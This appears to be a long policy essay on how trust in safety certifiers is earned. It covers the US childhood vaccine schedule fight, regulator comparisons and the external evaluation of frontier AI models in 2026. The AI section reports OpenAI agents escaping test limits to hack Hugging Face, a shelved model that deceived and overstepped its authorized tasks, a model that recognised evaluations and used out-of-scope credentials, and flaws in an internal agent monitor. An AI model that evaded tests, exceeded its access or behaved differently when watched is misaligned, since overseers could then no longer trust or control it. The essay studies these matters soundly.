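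Doctors, states and courts all responded to the changes at the CDC. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) had begun publishing its own recommendations in August 2025. Kennedy called them "corporate-friendly" and warned doctors that federal law might not protect them from lawsuits if they departed from the CDC's list. On January 26, 2026, the AAP issued a full childhood schedule, largely unchanged from the previous year's. A dozen medical organizations endorsed it, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *AAP childhood vaccine schedule drives debate about safety and necessity*. In Axios' *Trump's vaccine changes pit doctors against the government*, a spokesman for Kennedy's department attacked the academy's independence, saying it was serving its top corporate donors, which make most of the vaccines.

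By January, at least 19 states had said they would follow the AAP instead of the CDC. By March 10, 30 states had stopped using the CDC as their benchmark for some or all childhood vaccines, according to KFF's *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes*. Only 24 states then had Democratic governors, so several of the 30 must have had Republican ones. The split between authorities was therefore only partly along party lines. Fourteen states had also sued over the changes, according to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026).

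The AAP and other medical groups had also sued, and on March 16 Judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in their favor. He put the January schedule on hold, along with 13 of Kennedy's appointments to the committee and the votes those members had taken. Federal law requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced for the work they do. Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines, even assuming the two newest were qualified. He also held that the CDC could not change the schedule without consulting the committee. But he found that the groups had not shown they were likely to succeed against Kennedy's May 2025 order on COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. The ruling was temporary and concerned procedure, so it did not settle which schedule was better for children.

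The schedule went back to its May 2025 version, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* explains. The government appealed in April. On August 10 Trump issued vaccine recommendations in his own name, again covering 11 diseases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) presented this as giving parents more choice. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026), the order cannot legally change the CDC's schedule because only the CDC's director can do that, after an open ACIP meeting.

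ACIP could not hold such a meeting. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported from the appeal hearing on October 6 that the committee had not met since Murphy's ruling and had canceled two meetings. The government was no longer defending the January schedule or the committee's votes and asked only for the power to appoint members again, arguing that any new members would probably need the court's approval. Some of the judges seemed to doubt that part of Murphy's order. David Barron, the court's chief judge and an appointee of President Obama, said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was justified.

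The dispute has left gaps in official advice. The FDA recently approved a new flu vaccine that did well in tests on older adults, but the CDC had made no recommendation on it by late September, according to *CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill* (Stobbe, 2026). Stobbe also reported less public discussion of whether good evidence supports giving children fewer shots, a question on which people of different parties might agree. A functioning committee could have examined that question in public.

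Medical groups have taken over part of the CDC's role. NPR's *Medical groups offer vaccine guidance to fill federal vacuum* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association and the Vaccine Integrity Project, an independent group based at the University of Minnesota, reviewed thousands of studies of COVID, flu and RSV vaccines. Four medical societies then issued their recommendations on the same day in September. Private insurers have promised to keep paying for the vaccines, and in most states pharmacists' authority to give them no longer depends on federal guidelines. The CDC extended its 2025 flu advice for another year and was otherwise largely silent.

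The AAP and the federal government are closer on some vaccines than their arguments suggest. For healthy children over two, the AAP recommends a COVID vaccine only if a parent wants one, which is close to the federal position of leaving it to families and their doctors. They differ more clearly on children under two, because the AAP thinks all of them should be vaccinated from the age of six months.

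Kennedy had said the new childhood vaccine schedule would rebuild trust, but so far it seems to have done the opposite. In a January KFF poll reported by CIDRAP, 53% of people who had heard about the changes said they trusted the federal health agencies less as a result, and 14% said they trusted them more. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but repeated polls also show a decline. Ipsos polls reported by CIDRAP found that trust in federal childhood vaccine recommendations fell between June 2025 and March 2026 by 15 points among Democrats, seven among independents and six among Republicans. The drop among Republicans is small enough that it could be chance, but the polls found no rise in any of the three groups.

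People prefer the AAP to the CDC when the two disagree, but the AAP has not won over everyone who distrusts the government. The Public Health Communications Collaborative found that online reactions to the AAP's schedule were mixed, and that many comments also expressed distrust of doctors and medical organizations. Vaccination rates were already falling before the split, so it will be hard to tell how much the split has contributed to the decline.

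### Appointment, funding, openness and second checkers

The table compares the bodies that gave the assurances, with British food safety before and after the reform.

| Body | Who appointed the people in charge | Who paid | What outsiders could see | Who else checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British agriculture ministry, to 2000 | Ministers ran it themselves | Taxpayers | Conclusions, but often not the reasoning | Other European governments |
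| Food Standards Agency, from 2000 | Ministers appoint the board | Mostly taxpayers; meat plants pay for inspections | Board debates and advice to ministers | European and French scientists |
| FAA, before the crashes | The president chose its head; Boeing chose many of the checkers | Taxpayers and air travelers; Boeing paid its own staff | Little of the technical evidence | Foreign regulators, who mostly relied on the FAA |
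| FDA, autumn 2020 | The president chose its head; career scientists ran the review | Taxpayers and fees from drug companies | Criteria, trial data and advisers' votes | Outside advisers and state panels |
| ACIP, from June 2025 | The health secretary | Taxpayers | Committee meetings, but not the decision on the January schedule | Medical societies, states and courts |

These four cases cannot establish what causes trust to rise or fall. They are well known because something went wrong, so they are not typical of regulators. In each case several things changed at once, and there is no similar, unchanged regulator for comparison. Beef sales began to recover before the Food Standards Agency existed, and Americans became more willing to take a COVID vaccine after an election and two very good trial results. The cases can show that an arrangement is possible, or that it failed to prevent a loss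 of trust at least once.

Trust in these bodies seems to depend more on whether their leaders can remove everyone who might disagree with them than on who funds or appoints them. Trump could put pressure on Hahn in 2020, but Marks and his staff still ran the review and could resign in public. Kennedy replaced a whole committee in two days. Boeing did not need to remove anyone because it had chosen the people who checked its work. Funding does not separate the trusted bodies from the distrusted ones, since taxpayers paid for both the agriculture ministry and ACIP, while the FDA relied partly on fees from the companies it regulated. Political appointment does not separate them either, since ministers or presidents chose the leaders in every case.

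Openness helped the FDA because the agency published its criteria before anyone knew the results, so it could not quietly lower the standard afterward. Open meetings alone did much less for ACIP, because viewers could see that some of Kennedy's appointees had little background in vaccines. British ministers before 1996 could have published more of their advisers' reasoning, and people would have learned earlier that the experts were less sure than the ministers sounded. Trust in beef might have fallen at the time, but to a level that matched the evidence.

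### Whether rival checkers restored confidence

A second checker can reassure people who distrust the first, or give them a reason to reject it. We can use the earlier formula to calculate when each should happen. Suppose Anna and Ben both start out 60% sure that a product is safe. Anna, who trusts the federal agency and distrusts the state panel, thinks the agency would approve 10% of unsafe products and the panel 90%. Ben thinks the reverse. Both believe that either checker would approve 95% of safe products and that the checkers judge independently.

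| Verdicts | Anna's belief that the product is safe | Ben's belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both approve | 94% | 94% |
| Agency approves, panel refuses | 88% | 8% |
| Agency refuses, panel approves | 8% | 88% |
| Both refuse | 4% | 4% |

Anna and Ben end up with the same belief when the checkers agree, though each of them trusts only one checker. If the checkers disagree, their beliefs move far apart, even though they started with the same view of the product. A rival checker therefore helps a divided public most when each side trusts one of the checkers and both checkers reach the same verdict.

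In 2020, state panels of experts chosen by Democratic governors endorsed a vaccine that Trump's FDA had authorized, which should have reassured Democrats who feared that he had interfered. But the panels were not fully independent of the FDA, because they relied on the same trial data. If the data had been wrong, both would probably have missed it. The panels' agreement was good evidence that politics had not distorted the FDA's decision, but it added little evidence about the vaccine itself. It also did not reassure Republicans who came to distrust the vaccine after Biden took office, because they did not trust the panels.

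Foreign aviation regulators did more of their own testing, and each could keep the MAX out of its airspace. Boeing wanted to sell planes everywhere, so it had a strong reason to satisfy all of them. The regulators in Europe and Canada shared technical standards with the FAA, which gave them a way to narrow their disagreements. Passengers there could eventually rely on two or three separate approvals. No political party in the United States had taken up the MAX as a cause, which probably also made agreement easier.

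Each side of the childhood vaccine dispute now has its own authority. The AAP publishes one schedule and the president has published another, and neither can make the other reconsider. Kennedy has told parents to "do your own research", which leaves them to decide which experts to believe before they can decide about a vaccine. The courts can rule on whether the government followed the law, but not on which children need a hepatitis B shot. A ruling may also look partisan to people who notice which president appointed the judge. The French dispute over British beef was similar, except that both governments belonged to the European Union, whose court could end the ban.

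If the AAP's doctors believed that the January schedule would harm children, agreeing with the CDC for the sake of unity would have been dishonest. It would also have made the AAP's future approvals less credible, since people would have learned that it endorses whatever the government recommends. The division comes from a real disagreement that a rival checker only makes visible.

Both schedules recommend the measles and polio vaccines for all children, and most adults consider these safe. In KFF's January poll, confidence was lower for vaccines that the government had dropped from its routine list, at 70% for hepatitis B and 65% for flu. The dispute may not have caused this difference. Axios reported that in a poll by KFF and The Washington Post the previous fall, before the January schedule, parents had already rated flu and COVID vaccines as much less important than those for measles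 and polio. The government may have dropped some vaccines partly because they were already unpopular.

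## How AI safety is checked and vouched for in 2026

Several kinds of outside checker now examine advanced AI models, but most of these checkers have less power than an aviation regulator. Although Boeing chose many of the people who checked the 737 MAX, only the FAA could certify the plane, and other countries could keep it out of their airspace. An AI company usually invites its outside checkers in, decides what they may see and can remove details from what they publish. The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market, but it has refused to release information about how it reviews models.

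People who can't follow AI safety tests can still ask who picks the evaluators, who pays them, what they can see, who can withhold their findings, and whether they can stop a release.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government runs and pays for AISI, which tests models before release only if their developers consent. It cannot block a release. In a written answer on December 3, a Foreign Office minister said the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, raising fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review such systems. Anthropic did let AISI test an early version of Mythos 5.2, which it announced two months later.

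AISI publishes some of its results, sometimes bluntly. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, dated December 1, 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. AISI disclosed that nobody was defending the network, that the models' safeguards were off, and that its own setup error had given the models extra access at the start. It concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, so a government body backed a company's unflattering claim about itself. But the report came out about two weeks after OpenAI released the newer model. And because AISI tested the models without safeguards, the results don't show whether the safeguards on the public version work.

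Some members of Parliament doubt that a voluntary system is enough. In July, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister about the incident, including whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. ARIA does not vouch for models, but the overlap gives people a reason to question how independent the British state is from the companies whose models it tests.

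### Federal review in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* that the government cited a risk of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and that Anthropic considered the risk minimal.

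The models returned on July 1. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*, described new safeguards, including one that sends requests that trigger the security controls to an older model. Neither the withdrawal nor the return shows who was right about the original risk. Anthropic might have fixed a real danger or added unnecessary safeguards to get its product back.

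SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reported in late June that, at the administration's request, OpenAI would first offer its next model to a small group of partners. This was not an order, but OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse after seeing a rival lose its best products for 19 days. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the voluntary framework had become a licensing system in practice.

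A certifier that has refused a product should be more believable when it approves one, but only if people think it refused for safety reasons. The administration had been in a public dispute with Anthropic that year, so a Democrat could easily see the June order as punishment, while a Republican might see it as the government doing its job. Published criteria would give both something to check, as the FDA's did in the autumn of 2020. But in November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the framework operates. The government has the clearest power of any checker to stop a release, but it gives the public the least information to judge it by.

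### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with staff-like access to an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to admit such evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started this work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools.

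Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators can read this material and publish their conclusions. It thinks these evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. This is an improvement on an earlier METR review, which Anthropic could veto. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

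METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which ran from August 12 to October 29, shows what an evaluator can do with close access to a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

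Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic kept some control over what METR could examine. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the review, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so outsiders cannot know whether the result would have embarrassed Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR also did not try out the unreleased models, though it had not asked to.

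The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed in reply that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other companies how to go faster.

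A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, writing, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping secrets from competitors but saw no reason to keep them from a committee that would read the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Byrne's argument seems stronger, unless Anthropic has grounds to expect a leak. When a company shows its evidence only to a reviewer it chose, the public has to trust both the company and the reviewer.

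Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The comparison with banks fails on authority, because a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

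### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms of their access differ, but all are narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. OpenAI approves each person and covers the computing costs, but does not pay Transluce. The team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce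 will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce says the arrangement "is not comparable to" employee-level access.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It controls the rest of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

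Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rules for what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

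METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, but he welcomed the program as a whole because OpenAI had started it voluntarily.

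In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), other researchers said the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

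An earlier exercise suggests that even brief access can reveal real problems. In three weeks of work inside OpenAI, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

### State and European law

Companies can end voluntary arrangements when they like, so legislators have begun to require some checks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. It also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Of the provisions in the three state laws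 discussed here, this one applies most directly to safety assurances, but proving that a statement was misleading may require evidence that only the company has.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, explained in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Companies that large could easily pay the fine, so the publicity may deter them more than the fine does.

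Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster called the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits don't start until 2028, and new models currently appear every few months. None of the three states requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the law's requirements, before a company can sell an AI system for a high-risk use such as screening job applicants. For most such uses, the developer does the assessment itself and then puts the CE mark on the product, so the mark is usually not proof of an outside audit. The Act requires an outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one, such as medical devices. These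 rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them until December 2027 or later.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not need a conformity assessment. Developers of the most capable ones must test them for serious risks and report incidents, and the Commission can demand access to a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers should also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than an existing safe one or no qualified evaluator is available. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its main safety document under both Californian law and the European code. OpenAI writes the framework itself and is then legally required to follow it.

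| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | Who can hold back findings | Can the checker stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government, but developers can decline | Taxpayers | Models before release | The institute publishes selected results | No |
| US federal review | The government | Taxpayers | Models up to 30 days before release | The government | In effect, yes |
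| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not Anthropic, apart from free use of its models | Internal tools, data and staff | Anthropic can require redactions | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Not OpenAI, apart from computing and equipment | A few models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal models | No, but a board committee sees the full report |
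| EU assessment of high-risk uses | Usually the developer checks itself | The developer | Everything | The developer | The developer may not sell a system that fails |

The table's entry on who pays METR applies to the research assessment that ended in October.

### Assurance levels and the case for public evaluators

The word "audit" can cover very different amounts of checking, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

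| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice |
| 2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Take still less for granted, across more of the company's systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
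| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic probably falls between the first two levels of the scale. It drew on far more confidential information than most earlier reviews, but it covered one question instead of the whole company, and Anthropic withdrew part of the evidence. In low-trust publics, someone who thinks an AI company would deceive its auditors has good reason to insist on the fourth level, which nobody can yet provide.

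Brundage and colleagues also want rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before taking jobs at companies they had audited. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American body that oversees company accountants, would supervise the auditors. It could strip an auditor of accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. None of this exists for AI yet. The proposal would give the public one more institution to trust, though one with no AI companies as clients.

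In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems in other industries and concluded that public bodies should take a larger role and carry out the most safety-critical tests themselves. These tests require access to a model's inner workings. Their reasons were that the risks are high, the information is sensitive, and companies' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors could still handle company governance, security and tests that need only ordinary access, under public supervision. Public bodies might need hundreds of staff to do this in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

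Their argument is persuasive on competence and incentives, but it does not cover partisan reversal. An American public evaluator would answer to an administration that about half the country voted against, and the current administration has not released the terms of its reviews. Public evaluation may work better in Britain, where AISI has published unwelcome findings about powerful companies, but AISI would need a legal right of access so that companies could not refuse it.

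### What safety tests can miss

Even an honest evaluator with good access can get the wrong answer. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before the public gets it, and a model that pursued its own aims could do harm there, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model and how staff respond to warning signs. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is in the business of embedded evaluation, so it gains if people accept this argument, but the incident supports it.

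Models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this possibility doesn't mean the model acted on it, but it makes good results harder to interpret. Pogorelec reported that in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may be much more careful, or it may be better at recognizing such scenarios. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's suspicions make its real-world behavior harder to predict.

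Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations, but never when it identifies a situation as a likely test, which it does in 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests, evaluators would see about five failures instead of 50. Even if they reported every failure they saw, their estimate of 0.5% would be a tenth of the real rate.

Models that recognize tests weaken an assurance even for people who trust the certifier. The trusting listener in the earlier example thought the certifier would pass 10% of unsafe systems, and was 93% confident after hearing "safe". If test recognition raised that share to 40%, the listener's confidence should be only 78%. Making the certifier more independent would not help, because the problem is with the test.

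Embedded evaluators can avoid part of the problem by studying records of real use, where a model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion by OpenAI's models when the company uses them internally, and Transluce will read transcripts from past training runs. Both approaches still depend on complete records and on written reasoning that accurately reflects what the model is doing.

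### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's claims have had more published outside review than most, so they are the best test of whether such claims deserve belief. In February 2026 the company reported a very low risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

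The August report raised a subtler problem. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best estimate. But readers could not tell from it how close to two that estimate was, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference.

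The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for progress of this kind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Five days later, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models. Anthropic may have reached that decision without METR's review, so the timing does not show that the review caused it.

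METR's criticism is some evidence against the charge that it only says what Anthropic wants to hear. A determined skeptic could answer that METR has criticized the company's reasoning twice and accepted the reassuring conclusion both times. METR's delay is harder to defend, since its verdict on the July models came out almost four months after the date it referred to and four days before Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

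### Doubts inside the companies

Outside evaluators learn a lot from employees, who know which questions to ask. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, but that talking to METR was his job.

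Outsiders can't tell from the two sides' statements who is right. A company has to protect its secrets, and a well-meaning researcher can share them carelessly. But even if OpenAI was right, the firings could make evaluations less informative, because employees who are unsure what they may say to an assessor will probably say less. The three researchers warned that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. Assessors would find it hard to detect such silence, particularly if they may speak freely only to employees the company has approved.

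In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

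"Many" could mean a small minority of either workforce, and employees with doubts have more reason to talk to reporters. Their fears also don't contradict the published assurances, which mostly concern weaker models already on sale. But if the employees are right, the most worrying models are the ones the public hears least about. Transluce may not publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models, and METR had not tried out Anthropic's unreleased ones for its assessment.

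### Checks that delayed or stopped a release

Companies' own checks have held back several models. OpenAI (2025) gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release until it resolved its safety concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it has used that power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to hold OpenAI to its nonprofit mission, found his testimony in the records of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Knowing about these delays would help a skeptic judge whether the committee can say no, but the public learned of them because of a lawsuit.

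In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a month before its planned release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Dropping a product weeks before launch is expensive, so the decision is more convincing than a statement of principle. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and the public has to rely largely on the company's word that the faults are gone.

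Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the training delay. He has also called for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which is some evidence against the cynical view that the company was trying to head off regulation.

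The US government is the only outsider known to have taken a leading model off the market in 2026, which it did in June. Embedded evaluators can embarrass a company, and at OpenAI they can take their findings to a committee with real power, but they cannot hold back a model themselves. Anthropic will decide for itself when its filters are good enough to resume releases.

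## Tests of arrangements that require less trust

AI companies choose most of the outsiders who check their models, so people who distrust the companies have reason to doubt the checkers too. Some arrangements require less trust, such as picking the auditor by lottery, having political rivals check together, or making an insurer pay if the product fails. These arrangements might make checkers more truthful, which researchers can measure by repeating the checks. They might also make the public more willing to accept what the checkers report, but that needs separate evidence.

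### Auditors the company does not choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. Auditors could check the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for a false report. But an audit often cost less than the pollution measurements it was supposed to include, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

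*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement at 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. At the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of about $900 an audit from a central fund. Plants under the old system reported paying $480. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned more.

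Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

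Favorable reports were also more reliable under the new system. Under the old one, 56% of readings met the standard, but auditors reported that 85% did. If auditors never failed a reading that met the standard, a reported pass was correct 66% of the time under the old system and 92% of the time under the new one. In the earlier formula, *b*, the chance that a certifier passes something it should fail, dropped from about 65% to 14%.

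Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. Their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings that met the standard hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases at over ten times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

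The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as it began. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges that repeated the readings might have begun colluding with the auditors. 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that supported the study, reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in January 2015. The researchers measured what auditors and plants did, but not whether people living near the plants believed the new reports.

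### What would carry over to AI

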